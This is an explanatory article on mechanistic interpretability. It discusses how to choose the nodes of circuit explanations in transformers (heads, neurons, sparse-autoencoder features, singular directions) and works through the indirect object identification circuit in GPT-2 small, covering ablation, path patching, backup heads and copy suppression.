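# Architectural components and learned features as the nodes of circuit explanations

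## Circuits and the choice of their nodes

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that explains what a trained neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Nobody designs that computation; training adjusts the network's numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs are good. The people who ran the training usually cannot say which numbers do what. A common form of explanation is the circuit, which identifies a small part of the network that produces one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and describes what each piece does and how the pieces affect one another.

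Researchers can choose the nodes of a circuit explanation in more than one way. Some nodes are components of the architecture, which engineers build out of repeated blocks. Others are features that researchers find by analysis, often by training a second model on the internal activity of the first. The choice comes before any result, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that wrong assumptions about a network's basic units leave the later analyses "doomed". That word is a little strong, since an explanation in badly chosen units can still be true. But such an explanation may group things that work differently, or separate things that work as one.

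### How a transformer computes

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is a few hundred long in small models and can run to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the rule for layer i at one token position is

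rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where r₀ is the token's starting vector, aᵢ is what the attention part of the layer adds, and mᵢ is what its multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The token with the highest logit is the one the model rates most likely to come next.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this running sum in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and most later circuit work uses their description. The stream is a channel that does no processing of its own. A part of the network reads from the stream by multiplying its current value by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a unit in layer 2 can act directly on a unit in layer 9.

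Attention moves information from one token position to another. Each attention layer has several heads, which add their outputs to the stream independently. For each position, a head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The head computes them by comparing a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each candidate. Researchers loosely say that the head "looks" at the positions with large weights. The head then multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, averages the results according to the weights, and multiplies by another matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream. For example, when the model is about to choose a verb after "The keys to the cabinet", a head might put nine tenths of its weight on "keys" and copy only the fact that the noun is plural.

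Elhage and colleagues showed that where an attention head looks and what it copies are separable, because one pair of matrices determines the attention weights and another pair determines the content. This split comes from the architecture rather than from training. A head also often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to parts of the residual stream that do not overlap.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. Each number in the longer list is a neuron, or hidden unit. Confusingly, in the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026), an "MLP neuron" is by default one of the residual-stream coordinates that the layer reads and writes, and users must select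 an option to get the hidden units instead. Most interpretability researchers mean the hidden unit, and there is good reason to, because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden number separately and so gives those coordinates a special status. The stream's coordinates have no such status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior.

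### Circuits and the tests for them

Substituting each layer's sum into the next expresses the whole model as the sum of the starting vector, the output of every head and the output of every MLP layer. Each of those outputs depends on what came before it, so the model can be drawn as a graph. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, which has a node for every head and every MLP layer and an edge wherever the output of one feeds into another. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that circuit researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its graph has 144 head nodes and 12 MLP nodes, each with an edge to every node in later layers.

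A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. A node is a unit of the circuit that a researcher intervenes on and assigns a role. An edge is the influence of one node on a later one. These definitions allow nodes to be heads and MLP layers, neurons, or learned units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts the same unit at two token positions as two nodes, so a neuron can play one role at the noun and another at the verb.

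Evidence that a node matters comes from changing it. Ablation removes a node's activation, by setting it either to zero or to its average over a dataset, and the researcher watches what happens to the output. Patching replaces the activation with the one that the same node had on a different input. After "The parents" a model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. Run the model on the first text, but give one head the activation it had on the second. If the preference for "are" shrinks, that head was carrying information about number. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat all such experiments as measurements of one quantity, the indirect effect of a node z on an input x:

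effect of z = s(x, with z at its own value) − s(x, with z set to another value)

Here s is whatever score of the output the researcher wants to explain. In the example it would be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

Measuring every node's effect by ablation takes one run of the model per node, so the choice of nodes determines whether it is practical. The five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (Li and Subramani, 2026) each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. With that many nodes, researchers usually estimate all the effects at once from gradients, the slopes of the score with respect to each activation. Mueller and colleagues caution that these estimates are not themselves interventions and are sometimes wrong. Researchers thus tend to select the nodes of a fine-grained circuit using approximations, which makes it more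 important to test the finished circuit by real ablation.

Two measures do that. Write M for the full model, C for the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, C̄ for the model with the circuit itself ablated, and ∅ for the model with every node in the graph ablated. With s now standing for the average score over a dataset, Arora and colleagues define

faithfulness = (s(C) − s(∅)) / (s(M) − s(∅))

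completeness = (s(C̄) − s(∅)) / (s(M) − s(∅))

Suppose the full model scores 5, the fully ablated model 1, the circuit alone 4.6, and the network without the circuit 1.4. Faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9, and completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and, despite the name, completeness 0, because the network without it scores no better than the fully ablated model. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out nodes that reduce the score.

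Both numbers depend on what the researcher puts in place of the missing activations. Chen and colleagues report that circuits found by patching typically fail when the rest of the network contributes zero. A good score also does not show that the model has no other way of doing the task, so "a circuit for the task" is a safer description than "the circuit". Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for two subgraphs that could each choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence, penalizing the second for reusing edges from the first. Both got every example right, and they shared 96 of 2,351 edges, or 4.1%. With either one removed, the rest of the network was correct about 46% of the time, so each would have passed as the circuit if it had been found alone.

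### The candidates, from coarse to fine

| Node | What it is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | Everything one layer adds to the residual stream | The architecture |
| Component | One attention head or one MLP layer | The architecture |
| Singular direction | One of the orthogonal read-and-write directions within a weight matrix | Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple pieces |
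| Neuron | One hidden number inside an MLP layer | The architecture |
| Feature | A direction that is active on few inputs | Training a sparse dictionary on the model's activity |
| Parameter subcomponent | A piece of a weight matrix that reads one direction and writes one direction | Parameter decomposition, which trains a set of such pieces to stand in for the weights |

The order from coarse to fine is less strict towards the bottom. A neuron is part of an MLP layer, but a feature is not part of a neuron. A feature usually draws on many neurons, and a neuron usually contributes to many features. Neurons and features are alternative ways of dividing the same activity, and neither is simply finer than the other.

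Architectural units have a large practical advantage because there are finitely many of them, so researchers can check every attention head, for example. A vector space has infinitely many directions, so, as Mueller and colleagues note, finding useful ones normally requires extra parameters from outside the model, and these introduce errors and artifacts. Whole layers are easy to test but explain very little, since knowing that layer 8 matters doesn't tell us what it does.

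The most common source of learned nodes is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation x, which is a vector from somewhere in the model, and computes a long list of feature activations f. It then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + e

In the first line, W is a learned matrix, b and c are learned constants, and g is a nonlinear function that typically sets negative numbers to zero. In the second line, each dₖ is the direction of one feature, and fₖ is how active that feature is on this input. Training rewards rebuilding the activation accurately with few active features, so most of the fₖ are zero on any given input even though the dictionary is large. The SAEs that Arora and colleagues used have eight times as many features as the activation has coordinates.

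The last symbol, e, is the error term, the part of x that the dictionary fails to rebuild. If x is (3, 1.2) and the active features add up to (3, 1), then e is (0, 0.2). A graph that drops e describes the dictionary's approximation of the model rather than the model itself. Researchers therefore often keep it, and Arora and colleagues let it enter a circuit as a node whenever its estimated effect is large enough. Including the error term accounts for what the features miss, but the term has no interpretation, so a circuit that depends on it for much of its faithfulness leaves much of the behaviour unexplained.

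A transcoder has the same form but reproduces an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its features stand in for the layer's neurons. A cross-layer transcoder also writes to later layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) singles out as a weakness that features of all these kinds are not a unique decomposition of the model's activity. Two researchers with equally good dictionaries can therefore end up with different nodes.

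### Why one unit need not have one job

Early work on neural networks borrowed the "neuron doctrine" from neuroscience, the assumption that the single neuron is the basic unit of function. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recount how this assumption failed as researchers kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated kinds of input. The leading explanation is superposition. A vector of a thousand numbers has only a thousand perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more than a thousand features along nearly perpendicular directions, provided that few are active at once. Each neuron then responds slightly to many features. Researchers disagree about how much of a problem this is in practice, and Arora and colleagues argue that neurons work about as well as SAE features for some tasks.

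Attention heads have the same problem, but it is harder to see because a head's output is a vector of many numbers, which can carry several messages at once. Mueller and colleagues judge heads to be almost always polysemantic. *Beyond Components* (2025) examines head 6 in layer 9, part of the circuit that completes sentences with the right name, and separates directions within it that have different functions, including marking which entity is salient and handling the start of the sequence. A single label for the head would either leave out some of these functions or be too vague to distinguish them.

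The mismatch also occurs in the opposite direction. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) finds that in graphs whose nodes are features, a single edge between two features can pass through dozens of attention components. Many heads jointly carry out what the graph shows as one step, and a list of those heads would describe that step poorly. Ablation can miss this spread across heads. Mueller and colleagues note that when a researcher removes one head, others may compensate, so the output hardly changes and the removed head looks unimportant.

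Some concepts also need more than one direction to represent them. Mueller and colleagues point to models that arrange the days of the week around a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and neither is meaningful on its own.

### Too coarse and too fine

Whatever kind of nodes a circuit uses, a node is therefore too coarse if a researcher can change parts of it separately and get different effects on the behaviour being explained. The graph is too fine if the researcher can merge some of its nodes without losing any such difference.

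A small example with made-up numbers shows both faults. Suppose u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the residual stream, and an attention head writes 2u + 3v. The answer's score equals the amount of u in the stream, and no other unit writes any u.

| Intervention | What the head writes | Score of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2u + 3v | 2 |
| Remove the whole head | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the u part | 3v | 0 |
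| Remove the v part | 2u | 2 |

Ablation confirms that the head produces the answer, but the head is too coarse a node because only one of its two parts affects the answer. The other part, v, is larger, so a researcher who inferred the head's role from what it mostly writes would describe v. That description would be accurate but irrelevant to the answer.

Suppose a dictionary replaces the u part with two features. Both point along u, and their activations are equal on every input, here 1 each. Removing either feature lowers the score from 2 to 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. The score is the sum of the two activations, so a single node carrying the total predicts the results of all these interventions. The graph with two u features is therefore too fine, and they can be merged without losing any of these predictions.

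A coarse node can even hide a cause completely. Suppose the answer's score depends on 3u − 2v instead. The head now contributes 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 0, so ablating it does nothing. Removing the u part alone lowers the score by 6, and removing the v part alone raises it by 6. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses a medical case with the same structure. Total cholesterol includes both LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Patients with the same total can therefore face quite different risks, and the effect of a given total on the heart is undefined until we specify how much of each it contains.

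A difference in size alone does not count as a different effect. If 2u is cut into 1.5u and 0.5u, removing the pieces lowers the score by 1.5 and 0.5, but the total still predicts the score, so the cut reveals nothing. The two questions can also only be used to test a division that someone has already proposed. For example, 2u can be written as the sum of (2u + v) and −v. Removing the first piece lowers the score by 2 and removing the second leaves it unchanged, but this difference may not reflect a real division in the network, which may never produce one piece without the other. A split is more trustworthy if its parts vary independently on some inputs.

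Whether a node is too coarse or too fine depends on the behaviour and the inputs. If a second answer depends on v, its circuit needs the v part and can drop the u part. Two features that rise and fall together on every sentence of a test set may vary separately on other text. Li and Subramani use the terms differently. They call components too coarse because they appear in the circuits of unrelated tasks, and neurons too fine because few recur from one example of a task to the next. These are useful signs, but two tasks might share a head simply because both need the same operation.

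Philosophers of causation discuss the same problem under the name of proportionality. In their standard example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target, and the question is whether it pecked because the target was scarlet or because it was red. Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, holds that a cause should be, as far as possible, both required by its effect and enough for it. This favours red, since any other shade of red would have worked. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, makes this a matter of degree, since the claim about scarlet is true but leaves out what would have happened with other reds. He also holds that finer variables are irrelevant if, once the coarser variable's value is fixed, further changes in them make no difference to the effect. For example, the positions of single molecules hardly matter to a gas once its temperature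 and the like are fixed. On Woodward's account this permits the coarser description without requiring it, because a full list of shades, marked with which ones trigger pecking, captures the same dependence less economically. Combining distinct causes in one variable, however, does lose information. If tickling the pigeon also makes it peck, we cannot predict the effect of a blindfold from a single variable for "red target or tickling". Similarly, a circuit leaves out real dependences if its nodes are too coarse, but not if they are too fine. But Woodward also insists that an explanation has to display the dependence, which an unreadable graph of thousands of nodes does badly.

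## Indirect object identification with attention heads as nodes

Indirect object identification is one of the most studied tasks in circuit research. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small predicts that word, using attention heads as nodes. They built sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, always repeating one of the two names as the giver. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

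A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the remaining one. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out this procedure. Their nodes are heads at particular token positions, such as the second "John". To knock out a node, they replaced its output with its average over sentences from the same template that contain three different names. This average keeps information about the sentence's grammar but removes information about which name is repeated.

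### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes a head's output and lets everything after it respond, so it cannot distinguish the head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these effects. For example, path patching can test whether head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, both counted from zero) influences where head 9.9 attends.

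1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with every head fixed at its original output, except that 8.6 gets its output from the other version. The MLP layers recompute as usual. Record the query that head 9.9 would now form.
3. Run the original sentence once more, give head 9.9 the recorded query, and let everything after it respond normally.

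If the logit difference falls, 8.6 was supplying information that helped set 9.9's attention pattern. The same procedure works for a head's keys, for its values (the content it copies) and for the final logits. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, at each stage looking for heads that directly affected the ones they had already found. They then studied each new head's attention pattern to work out its role.

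### The seven classes of heads

The table lists the steps in the order information flows, which is the reverse of the order the search found them. The positions refer to the sentence about Mary and John.

| Class | Heads | Position | Mainly attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Records at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
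| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Heads 0 and 7 in layer 9; heads 1, 2, 6 and 10 in layer 10; heads 2 and 9 in layer 11 | Final "to" | Varies | Helps to raise "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

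The researchers found the previous token heads last, when they patched paths into the keys of the induction heads. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A occurs again, an induction head attends to B. It can find B only because a previous token head has already marked B as the token after A. In the example, A is "John" and B is "went", or "and" if the sentence names John first.

Patching paths into the values of the S-inhibition heads revealed two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. Patching paths into the keys revealed three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention is more diffuse. On sequences of random tokens, the first four heads behaved as their labels suggest. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not trace how an induction head, which normally helps to predict the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, comes to supply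 the position of a repeated name.

The S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) turned up as the heads that affect the name movers' queries. To find out what they write, the researchers replaced their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Some alterations changed which name was the repeated one, and others changed where that name had first occurred. Let P be 1 if the information about position is the original and −1 if it is reversed. Let T be 1 if the information about the name is the original, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name, and −1 if it is reversed. Then the results roughly fit

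logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

so position matters more than the name itself. With both reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, which means that the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The graph of heads draws both kinds of information as a single influence of one head on another, although an experimenter can change them separately.

The name movers and negative name movers are the heads with the largest direct effects on the logits. Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy names in general by calculating what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. For more than 95% of names, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers showed the same pattern with the sign reversed.

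### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The 26 heads gave 87% of the full model's logit difference when every other head was knocked out and all the MLP layers were left running. Knocking out every MLP layer after the first brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so the heads depend on processing that the circuit doesn't describe.

A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 short. Faithfulness alone would favour the smaller circuit, so Wang and colleagues added a test of completeness, which is stricter than the measure of that name defined earlier. The test removes the same set of circuit heads from both the circuit and the full model, then compares their scores. If the circuit includes everything that matters, the scores should stay close whichever set is removed.

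The 26-head circuit passed the completeness test when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but the smaller circuit did not. When they searched for the most damaging sets, however, they found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the 26-head circuit and the model, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit is therefore incomplete in a way that its classes of heads do not explain.

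Minimality means that every head in the circuit is needed. To test this, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal each head's contribution. For example, removing all four S-inhibition heads from the circuit left a logit difference of 0.24, and restoring only head 8.10 raised it to 1.01. Each head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in at least one such comparison. This threshold is low, and some of the backup heads barely met it.

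The choice of heads does not depend much on one team's judgement. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, ranked heads with an automatic method that uses no patching. Across this task and two others, their method ranked a head from the hand-made circuit above one outside it about 97% of the time.

### Backup heads and ablation

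When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Path patching prevents this compensation by holding the other heads fixed. They had already used it to show that the name movers have the largest positive direct effects on the answer.

After the knockout, heads that had previously contributed little began to promote the right name. The researchers kept the eight strongest that did not already belong to another class and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these resemble weak name movers, two attend equally to both names, and the other two favour different occurrences of the repeated name. The eight are grouped by their response to the knockout, and the cut-off for membership was arbitrary. Wang and colleagues suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique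 that randomly disables parts of a network.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways in which this self-repair happens. Backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers already promote, so when the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it. Negative name movers suppress a name that the name movers promote, and suppress it less once the name movers are removed. The two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair on this task. An ablation score for a name mover therefore measures its contribution minus the compensation from other heads, which can be nearly as large as the contribution.

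### What the heads predict on changed prompts

The head-level account best explains the order in which information moves and the route it takes. This task requires comparing names at different positions, which only attention can do. The graph implies that information about the repetition appears first at the second "John", reaches the final "to" in layers 7 and 8, and affects the choice of name from layer 9 onwards. Wang and colleagues checked the first link by replacing the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with their outputs on sentences where the names were in different positions. This produced at least 88% of the drop they got by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the names but keeping their positions produced less than 8%.

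If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, repeating both names should cause mistakes. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again in the same place had no such effect, so the added length did not cause the errors.

That result supports the account, but the procedure as stated predicts a worse result than 23% errors, because discarding repeated names leaves nothing to output when both names are repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, followed this up with their own sentences, where Mary occurs two or three times.

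| Mentions of Mary | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, 26-head circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The model's score falls while the circuit's hardly changes, so on the third kind of sentence the circuit scores more than twice as high as the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced the gap to the way researchers run a circuit. The duplicate token heads belong to the circuit only at the second "John", and the knockout replaces their outputs everywhere else, including at the second "Mary". The later heads can then respond only to the repetition of "John", which always points to the right answer. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

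So the experimenters had built part of the solution into their choice of nodes. This could not show up in the original sentences because John's was the only repeated name in them. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the changed sentences, they recovered all the same heads, with some additional edges from the input. The heads were good nodes here, and the problem was restricting them to fixed positions.

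Even on the original task, a circuit averaged over both name orders hides the fact that the model has more than one way of finding the name. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence. In GPT-2, these circuits fell into groups that depended heavily on which name came first, and the same heads received different signals in different groups.

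### Failures on ordinary sentences

According to the three-step procedure, the place and the object should not affect the answer, which is Mary whether John hands over a book or a necklace. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested this by comparing the circuit's output with the model's on a million pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair was the input, and the other supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. The paper measured disagreement by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different.

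The average divergence was 0.59 when both sentences had the same place and object, and 5.15 when these could differ. Parts of the model outside the circuit evidently carry information about the place or object that alters the output. However, some of the divergence falls outside what Wang and colleagues tried to explain, which was only the choice between two names. In the worst cases, the circuit's most likely next word was usually "them".

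The failures among the matched pairs are harder to excuse. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence. Such cases are rare, but the sentences are ordinary. Many of the worst cases involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that some part of the model outside the circuit becomes active in romantic contexts. However, their data contained only eight objects, and "basketball" also appears several times among the worst cases, so romance may not be the right description.

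In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found a more general form of the problem by looking at sentences that GPT-2 itself gets wrong. On 26,000 new sentences, the 26-head circuit matched 99.3% of the model's right answers but only 14.2% of its 225 wrong ones. Because there are only two names to choose between, the circuit gave the correct answer on the other errors. The circuit therefore describes how the model gets answers right but mostly leaves out why it makes errors. Near-ties, where small differences can change the answer, do not fully account for this, because the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that the model had given with similar confidence.

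They then searched for omitted heads, again at particular positions, that would bring the errors back. Restoring 63 such nodes raised the share of reproduced errors to 75.1% and lowered the figure for right answers by 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

The restored nodes show that the object influences the choice of name. For the 137 newly reproduced errors, Zhang and colleagues changed what the added heads read at the object's position to what they would have read if the object had been a snack. The circuit then gave the right name in 107 cases. Most of these corrections depended on the S-inhibition heads, since 68 disappeared when the researchers held those heads' outputs fixed. The old heads were therefore doing roughly what their labels describe, but with an input that the published circuit lacks.

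Adding heads was enough to recover most of the errors, so the main problem here was that heads were missing, not that heads are too coarse a unit. Zhang and colleagues could show that the object's content matters, but they could not identify which property of a bone or a necklace makes the difference, because heads are too coarse for that question.

### Head 10.7: several roles or one

A label that fits a head on one set of sentences may not fit it on others. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a head in another small model, Pythia-160M, that an earlier study had called a previous token head. On 150 examples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. We might expect to find that most heads do several unrelated jobs once we look beyond a single task.

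Head 10.7 seemed to be a case of this. Wang and colleagues called it a negative name mover, which attends to the right name and lowers that name's logit. They guessed that it helps the model hedge, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The head also performs anti-induction, which looks quite different. On repeated sequences of random tokens, it lowers the logit of the token that would continue the repetition, and it does so more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small.

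McDougall and colleagues explain both behaviours with a single rule, copy suppression. If earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, head 10.7 attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which leaves more probability for "war". In the sentence about Mary and John, the head suppresses "Mary" because the name movers predict it and it occurs earlier. On random sequences, the head suppresses the predictions of the induction heads. The rule also explains the head's part in self-repair, because without the name movers it has much less to suppress.

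Some of the evidence comes directly from the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write after attending to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten the head would suppress most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of tokens, the head would attend most strongly to that token.

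They then tested how much of the head's behaviour the rule covers on general web text. They cut the head down so that it could attend only to tokens that the model was already predicting strongly, and could only lower the logits of the tokens it attended to. If D(reduced) is the average KL divergence between the normal model and the model with this reduced head, and D(removed) is the divergence when the head's direct effect is knocked out altogether, then

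share explained = 1 − D(reduced) / D(removed)

which came to 76.9%. This number needs some context. The same reduction preserved more than half the effect of many other heads, so a high score is less distinctive than it sounds, although 10.7 scored highest. A stricter version, in which the head's attention depended only on how strongly the model was predicting each token, preserved just 25%. That rose to 61% after the researchers grouped related words, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fitted an adjustment for each token. Copy suppression is probably the head's main job, but the account does not say exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

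Head 10.7 got its different names from different kinds of text, not from different parts of the head. Splitting it into a part that suppresses names and a part that suppresses repeated sequences would add detail to the graph but no new predictions, at least for the behaviour that copy suppression covers. A better description of the whole head removes the apparent need for smaller nodes. This does not work for every head. The name mover 9.9, for example, has several functions that researchers can separate.

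## Indirect object identification with directions inside heads as nodes

To separate the functions of a head such as 9.9, researchers can first divide it using its own weights. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi split every head of GPT-2 small into directions by singular value decomposition, then trained a mask to find the directions needed for indirect object identification. Other researchers use the same kind of directions to trace what makes a head attend to a particular word.

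### Splitting a head's matrices

In GPT-2 small, the residual stream at each position is a vector of 768 numbers. Let x be the vector at the position where a head is working, such as the final "to", and let y be the vector at a position it might attend to, such as "Mary". The head's query and key matrices combine into one matrix Ω, which gives the pair an attention score:

score = xᵀΩy

A function called softmax then turns the scores for all positions into attention weights. Singular value decomposition rewrites Ω as a sum of 64 pieces, because the head works in 64 dimensions:

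Ω = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

score = σ₁(x·u₁)(y·v₁) + … + σ₆₄(x·u₆₄)(y·v₆₄)

Each uₖ and vₖ is a direction of length 1. The u directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the v directions. The singular value σₖ is the size of the piece. A piece raises the score when x has a large positive component along uₖ and y has one along vₖ. For example, if σₖ is 2, x·uₖ is 3 and y·vₖ is 4, the piece adds 24 to the score.

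The value and output matrices, which determine what the head copies, split the same way. Each piece measures how much of one direction the attended vectors contain and writes a proportional amount of another direction to the residual stream. A head therefore has one set of directions for where it attends and another for what it writes. Ahmad and colleagues also included the head's constant terms, which brings the second set to 65 directions. They split the two matrices of every MLP layer as well.

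### Learning which directions to keep

Each direction k gets a mask value mₖ between 0 and 1. Training looks for the masks that minimize

loss = KL(p ‖ pₘ) + λ(m₁ + m₂ + …)

where p is the full model's probabilities for the next token and pₘ is the masked model's. The KL divergence penalizes masks that change the model's behaviour. The second term is a sparsity penalty, which charges for every direction kept, at a rate λ of 0.00015. The algorithm has five steps:

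1. Split the matrices of every head and MLP layer, and freeze the model's weights.
2. Run the model on a corrupted sentence, which differs slightly from the original and has a different answer, and store its activations.
3. Run the masked model on the original sentence. Multiply each direction that affects attention by its mask value. Feed every other direction a mixture of m parts original activation and 1 − m parts corrupted activation.
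4. Compute the loss and adjust the masks by gradient descent.
5. Repeat until the loss on held-out sentences levels off, then count the directions with masks above 0.01 as kept.

The mixture in step 3 works like patching, in that a direction with a mask of zero carries information from the wrong sentence rather than no information. Ahmad and colleagues did not mix activations for attention, because a single softmax would then have to combine two conflicting comparisons.

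The mask kept about 9% of the directions. The KL divergence from the full model averaged 0.21, and accuracy on the test sentences fell from 79% to 70%. Keeping the directions with the largest singular values, or random ones, instead gave a substantially higher divergence, so a direction's singular value is a poor predictor of its importance here. The heads that Wang and colleagues had identified tended to have high mask values.

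These results show that most directions are dispensable for the task, but the explanation is still large. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 such directions, and 9% of them is over 3,000 nodes. Some of the increase over Wang and colleagues' circuit comes from the MLP layers, which they left running in full. Even so, 3,000 directions are too many to assign individual roles by hand, and Ahmad and colleagues interpreted only a few.

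### The labels in heads 9.6 and 9.9

All the labelled directions in the table affect where the head attends. Each value is the amount that one direction adds to the attention score.

| Head | Direction | Proposed role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | 1 | Detects the start of the text | The first token scores 20 to 25 times as high as later ones |
| 9.6 | 7 | Separates entities from actions | Names average 3.52, and words like "went" average −4.44 |
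| 9.6 | 28 | Marks salient names | "Kevin" scores 5.22 at first mention and 2.07 at the second, and "the" scores 0.50 |
| 9.9 | 1 and 7 | Detect the start of the text | Both favour the first token over all others |
| 9.9 | 51 | Favours newly mentioned names | Early names score high, and repeated ones score low |
| 9.9 | 16 | Inhibits repeated names | Second mentions average 2.31 below first mentions |

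Direction 16 is the most informative of these for the task. Wang and colleagues had shown that the S-inhibition heads steer head 9.9 away from the repeated name, and this direction may be where that steering takes effect.

Other labels are less precise. In head 9.6, direction 28 gives "and" a value between 2.92 and 3.85, which is higher than the value it gives the second "Kevin", so it does not simply mark names. The two start detectors in head 9.9 seem to do the same thing and should probably be one node unless an intervention shows a difference between them. A start detector may not be a separate function, since heads commonly attend to the first token when they have nothing to contribute. In head 10.0, which Ahmad and colleagues also examined, direction 20 favors the right name in 54–59% of cases, barely above chance.

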